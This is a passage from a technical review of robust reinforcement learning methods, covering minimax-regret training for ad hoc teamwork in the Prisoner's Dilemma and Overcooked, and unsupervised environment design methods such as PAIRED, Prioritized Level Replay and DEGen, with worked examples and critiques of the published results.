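Utility avoids this drawback, but an opponent that minimises utility may choose a scenario where the agent has nothing to learn. Villin and colleagues argue that this can't happen if, in every scenario, at least two policies have different utilities, so they assume this condition holds. The assumption rules out partners who make the agent's behaviour irrelevant. They consider it realistic for cooperative tasks, where teammates can rarely cancel out everything the agent does.

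The condition seems too weak to make utility safe, because it requires only that the agent's behaviour makes some difference, however small. Suppose the agent can score at most 1 with one partner and up to 100 with everyone else. Once it scores above 1 with the others, the opponent has no reason to choose them, and the agent gets no more practice with the partners it could help most. Something similar happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment below.

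### Partners who are not on the list

To extend the guarantee to new partners, Villin and colleagues define the distance between two partners as the sum of the differences between their action probabilities in the state where they differ most. A partner who always cooperates is 0.5 away from one who cooperates 75% of the time, because the probabilities of cooperating and defecting each differ by 0.25. If a team has several unfamiliar members, they match the members in the order that gives the smallest total distance and use that total.

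The training scenarios form an *ε-net* if every scenario the agent might face is less than ε away from one of them. Let T be the number of steps and ‖ρ‖ the largest absolute reward in a step. Compared with the training scenarios:

- the maximin-utility policy's worst-case utility falls by at most εT²‖ρ‖/2
- the minimax-regret policy's worst-case regret rises by at most εT²‖ρ‖.

At each step, the new partner's different choices change the expected reward by at most ε‖ρ‖. They can also lead to a different state, which may cost up to another ε‖ρ‖ for every step that remains. Adding this up over an episode gives a total that grows with T². The regret bound is twice as large because the best possible score can change as well as the agent's own. (The sum is really εT(T + 1)‖ρ‖/2, because the published proof drops a term. The published bound still holds if no reward is negative, as in the two games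 they tested.)

This guarantee is uninformative for their own Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, where ε = 0.5, T = 3 and the largest reward is 5. It allows utility to fall by 11.25 in a game where total scores range from 0 to 15. The maximin policy's lowest training score is 3, so its guaranteed minimum is −8.25, which is below the lowest possible score. Limiting the fall to one point would require an ε of about 0.04, so every new partner's probabilities would have to be within about two percentage points of a training partner's. For an episode of 1,000 steps with rewards of up to 20, the same limit would require an ε of one ten-millionth.

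The bound on how much a new partner can change a score applies to every policy, however it was trained. Minimax training provides a better starting point because it gives the best worst case among the training partners. Average utility has no similar guarantee, since the new partners might all resemble the worst training partner.

### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The utility here is the agent's own reward, so exploiting a cooperative partner counts as a success.

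The agent trained with copies of itself and with nine simple partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that acts at random, and several that copy or reverse the agent's previous move. Villin and colleagues then tested the agent with 512 new partners, drawn at random within a distance of 0.5 of the training partners. They compared the two minimax methods with self-play, fictitious play (in which an agent trains with past versions of itself), and uniform training over all the scenarios.

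| Training method | Average utility, new partners | Lowest utility, training | Lowest utility, new partners | Highest regret, training | Highest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 8.34 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.26 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Uniform | 8.07 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 10.19 | 9.65 |
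| None (random actions) | 7.47 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

In training, each method did best on the measure it optimised, as the theory predicts. The uniform policy had the highest training average, at 8.54. The minimax-regret policy's average was 0.31 lower, but its highest regret was 1.18 lower, and its regret remained lower with the new partners. The changes between training and test were far smaller than the guarantee allows.

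The maximin figures look steadier than they should. An agent can score at most 3 against a partner who always defects, and only by defecting in every round, as the maximin policy does. But two copies of this agent also defect against each other throughout, so each gets 3 when it could have had 12, a regret of 9. The self-play scenario contains no other partner, so its score can't change when the partners do. The constant 3.00 and 9.00 therefore tell us little about how the agent copes with strangers.

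The opponent kept choosing scenarios where the other player defected, so the maximin policy never learned how to respond to a cooperator. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case utility with better average results and lower worst-case regret. The average could improve, but the worst-case regret could not as long as self-play counts, because in this game any policy that scores 3 against the constant defector must also defect against its own copy.

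The maximin policy even had the highest average with the new partners, probably because they were noisy versions of the old ones. Defecting always earns one more point in the current round, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner reliably rewards it later, and noise makes partners less reliable. The result is therefore decent evidence of robustness to noise but rather poor evidence of teamwork.

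*A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, an earlier draft of the work from 2024, used a harder test. The agent trained with four partners and then met 32 random ones, which did not have to be close to the four. The minimax-regret policy's highest regret rose from 2.11 to 8.45. The other trained policies had even higher maximums, but an agent choosing at random reached only 4.5, so training on a worst-case prior over the wrong partners can evidently be worse than not training at all.

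### Cooking with strangers

The main experiment used Collaborative Cooking, a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks prepare tomato soup in a small kitchen. Both get 20 points for each soup they deliver. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and the two can easily get in each other's way. The agents were recurrent neural networks, trained for 40 million steps in each of two kitchens.

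Villin and colleagues tested them with a new set of ten partners, made in the same way from a different random seed. They also used ready-made scenarios from Melting Pot, a public test suite for agents in groups. These are the results, averaged over the two kitchens:

| Training method | Average utility, new partners | Lowest utility, new partners | Highest regret, new partners | Lowest utility, Melting Pot |
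|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 224.9 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 148.7 |
| Uniform | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 106.3 |
| Fictitious play | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 | 40.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 29.0 |

An agent trained by either minimax method delivered about three soups with its least compatible new partner, compared with fewer than two after uniform training and almost none after self-play. These large differences appear in both sets of tests.

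There is reason for caution because each result comes from three training runs, and all three used the same training partners and the same test partners. The reported errors therefore reflect chance variation in training but not in the choice of partners.

A bigger problem is that the maximin policy also had the higher average score on the training scenarios, 266.9 compared with 209.7 for uniform training. Uniform training is designed to maximise this average, so no policy could have beaten it if training had succeeded completely. In one kitchen, the uniformly trained agent was still scoring close to zero with at least one training partner at the end. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing prior worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. That would be useful, but it means the experiment mixes two effects, and we can't tell how much of the advantage would remain if both agents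 trained until they stopped improving.

The regret estimates are also doubtful. On the Melting Pot scenarios, the policy trained to minimise regret had a higher worst-case regret than the maximin policy, 187.1 against 118.0. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best possible scores were too rough. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, supports this suspicion. In its tests, policies trained from scratch with a single partner sometimes scored lower with that partner than agents that had trained with a varied population and never encountered it. If the best possible score with a difficult partner is 300 but the estimate is 150, an agent that scores 120 has a true regret of 180. The algorithm calculates 30 and gives that partner too little weight.

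Overcooked may not be a very good test of coordination. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, expanded an agent's training to include states it might reach with unfamiliar partners. They found that the absence of these states from training accounted for most of the failures with new partners, so the agents had mainly lacked experience of those states rather than any subtler skill. Training on difficult partners could help simply by providing that experience.

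The maximin policy's lowest score was 225.3 with training partners and 66.0 with new ones. The same procedure generated both sets, so ten partners weren't enough to cover even the kinds of behaviour it produces. Finding better training partners would probably matter more here than improving the weights on the existing ones.

### Generating partners who expose weaknesses

Wang and colleagues try to find better partners. Their algorithm, ROTATE, repeatedly trains a new teammate to maximise the agent's regret, and then trains the agent with all the teammates generated so far.

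Without further constraints, such a teammate tends to learn sabotage. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that works well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. A perfect partner keeps its distance and scores well, while an ordinary partner triggers the stop and scores badly, so regret is high. But the agent learns little, because nobody can cook once the robot has stopped. Requiring only that the teammate be able to do well from the start of an episode doesn't exclude this robot, because it can do well with a perfect partner.

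ROTATE therefore also rewards a teammate for how well its best partner could do from the states the teammate reaches during training, including those it reaches with the current agent. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game that either player can end with a penalty. Teammates trained on ordinary regret almost always ended the game in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

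They then compared ROTATE with six other methods on a foraging task and five Overcooked kitchens, using 9 to 13 unseen teammates per task. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. In the other, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed in their own half, a method that generates return-minimising teammates did best. That method did worst on the foraging task and in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone. This fits the concern about utility as an objective, since a hostile partner does little harm to an agent that can work independently, but an agent that depends on its partner learns nothing from a hostile one.

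Wang and colleagues chose not to weight their stored teammates by a worst-case prior because they worry that training would concentrate on teammates with whom the agent cannot improve, for example because their habits conflict with those of other teammates. They cite Villin and colleagues among those who do use such a prior, and leave combining the two methods for future work.

*JaxAHT* compares many of these methods with equal amounts of training and careful tuning, and none is best everywhere. Two of the three strongest are ROTATE and fictitious co-play, which simply trains the agent with finished and half-trained policies from several independent runs. One of the weakest is COLE, which gives more weight to the teammates with whom cooperation is hardest. This idea is similar to the one behind Villin and colleagues' method, though the methods differ. *JaxAHT* attributes COLE's poor results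 to training teammates that were too much alike.

### Choosing partners and kitchens together

People will also want to use these agents in unfamiliar places. Unsupervised environment design methods automatically change the distribution of training levels as the agent learns. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to pairs of a kitchen and a partner. It uses 6,000 small generated kitchens, with earlier versions of the agent as partners. For each partner, the algorithm keeps a list of the kitchens where the agent and that partner scored lowest together. It favours the partner whose list contains the lowest score, and then that partner's worst kitchens.

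In five new kitchens, their agent scored higher with a simulated human than agents trained by three other methods, including uniform sampling. Twenty human participants also did better with this agent in all but the hardest kitchen, and on average they rated it the most collaborative partner.

You and colleagues found that selecting for low return worked better than selecting for high regret, and concluded that regret doesn't suit cooperation. Their reasoning is hard to accept. As Wang and colleagues point out, reducing regret with a fixed partner and kitchen is the same as increasing return. The two objectives differ only in which partner-kitchen pairs they select. The experiment also replaced true regret with a substitute based on how far results exceeded the agent's own predictions, which filled the lists with easy kitchens as training went on. The results are good evidence against that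 substitute in cooperative games, but much weaker evidence against regret itself. Computing true regret would have been impractical, because even ten partners in 6,000 kitchens make 60,000 pairs, each needing its own best response.

Selecting for low return can choose pairs too difficult for the agent to learn from, as You et al. acknowledge, and they plan to look for learnable pairs instead. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) already does this. It creates partners during training, without a stored population, and selects those at the edge of the agent's current ability. It can select kitchens at the same time. The paper's 2026 version reports consistently strong results on the foraging task and on two Overcooked benchmarks. This approach gives up the worst-case guarantee because it may leave out the hardest partners.

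Working with new partners in new kitchens remains difficult. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025), both the agents and the methods for choosing their training levels struggled with it. Varied training may still help a lot, even without an opponent. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trains agents for 3 billion steps in randomly generated kitchens, on the theory that practice in many kitchens also teaches them to work with new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) adds a varied set of partners. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen failed, and the agent trained with both varied kitchens and varied partners did better than the one trained with varied kitchens alone. With simulated humans in the five standard kitchens,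 the agent trained with both also beat agents that had trained in those kitchens, which it had never seen.

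## Generating training environments with an adversary

There are more than 10^43 ways to place 50 obstacles in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. Gradient descent-ascent over a finite list requires storing a prior weight for every maze, which is impossible with this many. One alternative is to train a second program to build the levels and reward it for levels that give the agent trouble. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the general problem unsupervised environment design (UED) in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

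The designers supply an underspecified environment, which is a partially observable decision process with free parameters θ. In the maze, θ gives the positions of the obstacles, the goal and the agent's starting square. The probability of the next state is P(s′ | s, a, θ), and fixing θ produces one complete level. The parameters can also vary from step to step, so θ may describe a sequence of pushes on a robot.

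A UED method is a rule Λ that takes the agent's current policy π and returns a distribution Λ(π) over parameter settings. Training on levels from that distribution changes the agent's policy, and the rule then returns a distribution for the updated policy. Domain randomisation is the simplest case, because Λ(π) is the same uniform distribution for every policy.

### An opponent that pushes the agent

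*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) is based on the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force pushing a robot's foot against its direction of motion. An agent that can cope with well-aimed pushes might therefore also cope with unfamiliar friction or mass.

The opponent is a second neural network that applies forces to chosen points on the robot. At each step, both networks receive the state and output an action, and the opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between improving the agent against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed agent.

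Pinto and colleagues compared training against an opponent with ordinary training on five simulated tasks, using 50 runs per task. With no pushes at test time, the best policy trained against an opponent scored 5,444 on a running task and 5,854 on a walking task, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. The methods were about equal on the other three tasks. The policies trained against an opponent also generally held up better when the robot's mass or the friction changed.

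These results depended on keeping the opponent fairly weak. The designers chose where it could push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong opponent can always prevent success. Dennis and colleagues showed this with a simulated hopping robot, raising the opponent's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training iterations. At full strength the opponent made the task impossible, and the agent's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training.

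A maze generator with the same objective walls off the goal. As in the earlier example with environment C, the agent then earns zero whatever it does and learns nothing. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that such methods assume someone has already tuned the set of permitted variations. Training can also be unstable. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), later researchers found convergence problems even in simple linear systems with quadratic costs.

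### PAIRED: a generator and two agents

Dennis and colleagues' answer was to reward the generator for regret. Their method, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks. The protagonist is the agent the designers want. The antagonist plays the same levels, and its score serves as an estimate of what is achievable there. Each round has four steps:

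1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in that level.
3. The trainer estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. A reinforcement learning update moves the generator and the antagonist towards higher regret, and the protagonist towards lower regret.

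Suppose an episode lasts at most 250 steps. An agent that reaches the goal at step M receives a return of 1 − 0.9M/250, and one that never reaches it receives 0. In a winding maze, the antagonist reaches the goal in 50 steps in its best episode, for a return of 0.82. The protagonist reaches the goal in one of four episodes, at step 150, for a return of 0.46 in that episode and an average of 0.115. The estimated regret is 0.82 − 0.115 = 0.705.

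The generator here chooses among only three mazes, each with probability 1/3 at first, to keep its update simple. The last two columns give the probabilities after one policy-gradient step of size 1, for PAIRED and for a hostile generator that only minimises the protagonist's return.

| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Estimated regret | PAIRED | Hostile generator |
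|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 31% | 28% |
| Winding | 0.82 | 0.115 | 0.705 | 39% | 35% |
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 37% |

The hostile generator moves towards the sealed maze, while PAIRED favours the one from which the protagonist can learn most. PAIRED also tends to begin with easy mazes. When the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.91 in a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps, but only 0.64 in one that takes it 100 steps. Regret is therefore highest in the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, so the generator has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

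The method relies on a competent antagonist. If the antagonist also fails every episode in the winding maze, the estimate is −0.115, or 0 if the trainer rounds negative values up, as Dennis and colleagues did in their best runs. The true regret is still at least 0.705, but the winding maze now scores no higher than the sealed one. The generator therefore shifts towards the open maze, and the protagonist gets less practice in the winding maze, where it most needs it.

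Luck causes the opposite error. If a level gives a reward of 1 or 0 based on a coin toss, no policy has any regret. Yet on average, the best of the antagonist's four episodes scores 0.94 and the protagonist scores 0.5, so the estimated regret averages 0.44.

The generator can also fail to start learning. In one variant, it filled in the grid one square at a time. The mazes that agents solved in this variant had paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained generator built mostly impossible mazes, where both agents score zero and the regret estimate gives the generator nothing to learn from.

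### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

Dennis and colleagues match each way of generating levels to a classical decision rule. Uniform sampling corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, associated with Laplace, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. An adversarial generator corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, and PAIRED corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule.

They also give a condition under which minimax regret is clearly the best of the three. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, the gap between the two is larger than the differences within each, and some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Minimax regret then chooses such a policy.

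The other rules, maximin and uniform sampling, can prefer a policy that fails in a level where another policy succeeds. If one policy earns 0 in both of two levels, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, maximin picks the first policy, which never succeeds. For uniform sampling, suppose there are five levels and a return of 75 or more counts as a success. Policy A earns 75 in every level. Five other policies each earn 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Each of the five averages 80 under a uniform prior, so uniform training prefers them to A, even though A succeeds in every level.

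This advantage disappears if the agent can randomise. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random earns an average of 80 in every level. Its regret is 20 everywhere, compared with 25 for A, so it is the minimax-regret agent even though it fails in a fifth of its episodes. No prior could make A the best response, since the five risky policies average 80 under any prior. The game between agent and prior has a value only with randomisation, so designers who want an agent that never fails can't rely on minimax regret alone. They could give the same reward for every success, which would make A the best policy here.

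### Tests in mazes designed by people

In the original experiments, the researchers tested agents trained by each method on new mazes designed by people. On a test called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with a hostile generator and none for agents trained on random levels. On another test, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none. Each success rate comes from five training runs with ten trials each. Dennis and colleagues had chosen their training settings using validation levels that included a different labyrinth and a different maze.

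These results are now dated, because agents trained on random levels have since done far better. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025), such agents, trained with a newer implementation, solved 76% of attempts across eight hand-designed mazes, and 51% on one of them, also called Labyrinth. The score of zero in 2020 therefore probably had as much to do with how well the agents were trained as with the choice of levels.

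### How PAIRED relates to minimax-Bayes

PAIRED uses roughly the same regret game as Kleine Buening and colleagues, with the generator's output distribution in place of the prior β and the antagonist's return in place of the best achievable utility. Both methods make a level more likely when the agent's regret there is high, but PAIRED adjusts the parameters of a network that builds levels, whereas minimax-Bayes adjusts the probabilities of known environments.

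Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a point where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium) and the generator and antagonist can't gain by changing theirs together. The generator's distribution is then a worst-case prior.

The condition about changing together is essential. If the generator always builds sealed mazes and both agents would fail in any maze, neither agent can gain by improving, because nobody can solve a sealed maze. The generator can't gain by opening the maze, because both agents would still fail. This is a Nash equilibrium with zero estimated regret, even though the protagonist can't solve anything. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that when the generator and antagonist fail to coordinate, PAIRED minimises regret only relative to the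 antagonist's policy.

Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that when the agent and the generator are both neural networks, the objective is neither convex for the agent nor concave for the generator. Concavity can fail even for a generator with one parameter, z. Suppose it chooses between two levels with regrets 0 and 1, and builds the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Expected regret is linear in that probability but S-shaped in z, so it is not concave in z. At z = −7, the generator builds the high-regret level less than once in a thousand tries, and the slope is so small that training barely increases that rate.

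Monette and colleagues therefore go back to a finite list of levels with a weight y(μ) for each. The weights maximise

Σ y(μ) R(π, μ) + αH(y),

where H is entropy and α sets how strongly it counts. This is close to the finite-list algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and it relies on the same convergence theorem by Lin and colleagues. The entropy term ensures that each policy has a single best set of weights, which changes smoothly as the policy does.

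The method provably reaches a point where neither side can gain much from a small change, although this may be only a local solution. Monette and colleagues tested a version that drops some of the theorem's assumptions because it performed better without them. This version beat earlier methods in two of three environments. So far, the theory supports reweighting known levels better than it supports generating new ones.

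### Diffusion models as generators

Generators trained by reinforcement learning tend to build levels that are too alike. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, avoid this by using a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample by removing the noise in small steps. They train it once, on random levels, so that it can produce the same variety. As the agent trains, they adjust each denoising step in the direction that raises the agent's regret, without retraining the model.

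The aim is to sample from the distribution Λ that maximises

average regret + H(Λ)/ω,

in which each level's probability is proportional to e^(ω × regret). At ω = 0 the distribution is uniform, and it concentrates on the highest-regret levels as ω grows. For the open, winding and sealed mazes above, ω = 2 gives probabilities of 18%, 66% and 16%, and ω = 5 gives the winding maze 94%.

Chung and colleagues prove that this softened game has a value when there are finitely many states, actions and levels. Its solution only approximates the minimax-regret policy. With n levels, entropy is at most ln n, so the agent's worst-case regret can exceed the minimum by up to (ln n)/ω. For the 13-by-13 mazes, ln n is above 100, so keeping this bound below 0.1 requires ω above 1,000. The actual excess may be much smaller, but rewarding variety more strongly weakens the worst-case guarantee.

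Adjusting the denoising steps requires knowing how regret changes with the level's parameters. A second network, the environment critic, predicts the distribution of the agent's returns in a level. The regret estimate is the average of the best few predicted returns minus the overall average. If the critic predicts a return of 0.8 in 30% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the estimate is about 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56. The agent in effect serves as its own antagonist, so the estimate has the weakness described earlier. If the agent never solves a solvable level, an accurate critic predicts only zeros and the estimated regret is zero.

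In the experiments, agents trained this way did better than agents from earlier UED methods in unfamiliar mazes and on unfamiliar terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model to simulate how an agent's test scores would change after training in a proposed level, without having to train the agent there. Its generator is rewarded for broad improvement rather than regret, so it doesn't search for a worst case.

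### Building the level while the agent explores

A generator that builds a whole maze in advance gets a single score at the end, making it hard to tell which obstacles mattered. Mead and colleagues' generator, DEGen, fills in a square only when it comes into the agent's view. Each choice can then receive credit for the regret that arises soon afterwards, and the generator makes no choices about squares the agent never sees.

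They also propose a new estimate of regret, maximised negative advantage. It uses the agent's value function V(s), a prediction of how much more reward the agent will collect from state s. Suppose the prediction is 0.3 at the start, rises to 0.7 at a junction, and falls to 0.1 after a wrong turn, with no reward along the way. If these values are correct and the maze contains no randomness, some policy can earn at least 0.7 by repeating the moves that led to the junction. The regret at the start is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Without discounting, the general bound is

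regret ≥ max over t of [reward collected before step t + V(s_t)] − V(s_0).

The score subtracts a later estimate of what the agent will get. In the example, looking two steps ahead gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Mead and colleagues combine these differences over many look-ahead lengths and average the results over the episode.

A learned value function can be too optimistic about impossible levels, so they set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This excludes sealed mazes, but it also excludes solvable mazes the agent has not yet solved, where true regret may be highest and a worst-case prior might put much of its weight.

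The table gives the agents' success rate in eight hand-designed test mazes, averaged over eight training runs. In the last three columns, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and the column headings give the size of the training mazes. The replay methods store random or edited levels and return to those with high scores.

| Source of training levels | No key, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
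|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEGen | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |
| Generator that builds the whole level first | 34% | 8% | – | – |
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – |
| Better of two replay methods with the new score | 92% | 90% | 77% | 43% |

The generator that builds whole levels did far worse than using no generator, which is a strong reason for caution about the basic design that PAIRED introduced. DEGen was clearly better than replay only in the largest mazes, and it takes about 26 hours per run, compared with six or seven for replay. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a replay method with an older score did best, though DEGen came close.

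DEGen is also a stronger opponent than any prior. Suppose the goal lies at the end of one of two corridors. If the level is fixed before the episode, an agent that picks a corridor at random finds the goal on its first try in half of its episodes, whatever the prior. A generator that builds the level as the agent moves can put the goal in the other corridor after the agent chooses. Randomising no longer protects the agent, so the equality between the worst-case prior and the minimax policy needn't hold for this game.

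### Environments written as code

A maze generator can vary only what its designers made adjustable. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by having a language model write each environment as a Python program. The same model then learns to solve these environments, which include games and tasks with simulated software tools.

For each environment, the model also writes a hint that should help without giving away the answer. The estimated regret is the average return with the hint minus the average return without it. In one task about audio, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, for an estimated regret of 0.35. The model with the hint replaces the antagonist, so a useless hint leads to an underestimate of regret, just as a weak antagonist does.

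The training distribution adapts to the agent here, because reinforcement learning trains the model both to design environments and to solve them. But regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% favours environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time, which steers the designer away from the hardest solvable ones. Liu and colleagues' equilibrium result, which holds under idealised assumptions when regret is the whole reward, doesn't carry over to this mixed reward.

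For a model with 30 billion parameters, the average score on eight benchmarks not used in training rose from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on the best fixed set of environments raised it to 53.0. Regret accounts for only part of the gain, because the designer also used a memory of earlier environments and passages from mathematical and scientific documents. Without the documents, its environments became nearly identical, and their diversity score fell from 0.68 to 0.04, out of a maximum of 1.

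The language model can also stay fixed while the levels adapt. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) give a language model the agent's recent success rates and ask it to write new levels for Craftax, a survival game. Each new level is a variation on one that the agent already solves at least half the time. The agents' average return was 17% higher than with the strongest earlier method, and they won some late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods always lost. Mitsides and colleagues reserve a fifth of all training for the ordinary game, so the agent keeps practising the task it will face, regardless of which levels the model writes.

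## Choosing which levels to replay

In the maze experiments of Mead and colleagues, a generator that learned to build whole levels did much worse than methods that drew levels at random and replayed the useful ones. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the basic method of this kind. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) needs only a simulator that always produces the same level from the same random seed. Like minimax-Bayes training, PLR changes how often the agent encounters each level, but it uses a scoring rule instead of a gradient.

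### Scores, ranks and old scores

Before each episode, PLR decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it scores the level by how badly the agent predicted its own reward. The predictions come from the agent's value function V(s), whose error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The level's score is

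S = average over t of |δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …|,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. If γ and λ are both 1, the errors add up to the reward the agent really collected after step t, minus the reward it predicted. An agent that expects 0.5 throughout an episode and earns 0.8 at the end gives the level a score of 0.3. It also gives a score of 0.3 if it earns 0.2, because the formula ignores the sign.

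PLR then ranks the levels from the highest score to the lowest. It replays level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rank_i)^(1/temperature) / Z + ρ × age_i / A,

where age_i is the number of episodes since the agent last played level i, and Z and A are the sums that make each part add up to 1. A lower temperature favours the top ranks more strongly.

With four levels and a temperature of 0.5, the rank weights are 1/rank², or 1, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.06, which give the levels about 70%, 18%, 8% and 4% of the rank-based part. The top level gets 70% whether its score is twice the next one or a hundred times as high, so one extreme score can't push its share any higher.

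The age term is included because scores go out of date as the agent changes. Suppose the agent last played the four levels 1, 2, 5 and 12 episodes ago. With ρ = 0.3, their final probabilities are 51%, 15%, 13% and 21%, so the lowest-ranked level is now the second most likely. In the tests on the Procgen video games, the best temperature was 0.1, which makes the weights 1/rank¹⁰ and gives the top level 99.9% of the rank-based part. The probabilities of the other levels then depend almost entirely on the age term. Jiang and colleagues saw gains only when they used both terms.

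Prediction errors should show where the agent can learn, because they are largest in levels where its results are still changing. The errors are small in levels far beyond its ability, where it always fails and soon learns to predict failure, and in levels it has mastered, where it correctly predicts success. On two sets of grid mazes graded by difficulty, PLR moved towards harder levels during training without being given the grades.

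With 200 training levels per Procgen game, PLR raised the average score on new levels by 28% compared with uniform sampling, and by 76% when combined with a method that distorts the agent's images during training. On its own, its improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In one of the maze tasks, an agent that replayed 6,000 levels did better on new levels than an agent that sampled uniformly from all of the roughly 4 billion levels.

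When there are too many levels to store, the usual solution is a fixed-size buffer that keeps those with high scores and discards the rest. Mitsides and colleagues use the same replay formula to choose among the levels their language model generates.

### Learning only from replayed levels

The original method had no worst-case guarantee. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, supplied one for a modified version. They describe the trainer as two opponents who share the work. A curator picks the levels with the highest regret and controls a share q of the agent's training, while a generator draws random levels for the rest. Suppose the agent, the curator and the generator reach a point where none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. Then the agent's worst-case regret is within

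2D(1 − q)

of the lowest possible, where D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility.

At q = 1/2 the bound equals D, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed D. At q = 1 the bound is zero. This suggested Robust PLR, which updates the policy only on replayed levels, even though this discards much of its data. It still plays new random levels to score them.

Replaying high-regret levels works at equilibrium for the same reason as the worst-case prior. The curator replays only the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and no other policy has lower average regret on those levels, so none can have lower worst-case regret.

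Random levels do not always spoil this. In the earlier example with environments A and B, the worst-case prior gives A a probability of 0.4. If the generator draws A and B equally often and the curator controls at least 20% of training, the curator can replay B often enough to bring A's overall share down to 0.4, and the agent still learns the 40:60 mixture of left and safe. If the curator controls less than 20%, the agent always goes left, and its worst-case regret is 6 instead of 3.6. Compensating for random levels is harder in a large space of levels, because the curator can add weight to a hard level but can't remove the weight that the generator puts on thousands of useless ones.

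The theorem assumes that the curator knows the true regret of every level and replays only those with the highest regret, whereas PLR uses estimates and gives some probability to lower-ranked and older levels. Jiang and colleagues also point out that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

The modified version, robust PLR, still did significantly better than ordinary PLR in unfamiliar mazes with the same number of policy updates. Both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. In a car-racing game, the agents trained on random curved tracks and then drove 20 copies of Formula One circuits. Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR there with half as many policy updates. PAIRED did badly because its generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks got simpler over time.

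Monette and colleagues later observed, however, that replay methods tend to work best when the agent also learns from some unfiltered random levels, which robust PLR rules out. The minimax argument concerns the end point of training, and random levels may help the agent reach it.

### Editing the levels that score well

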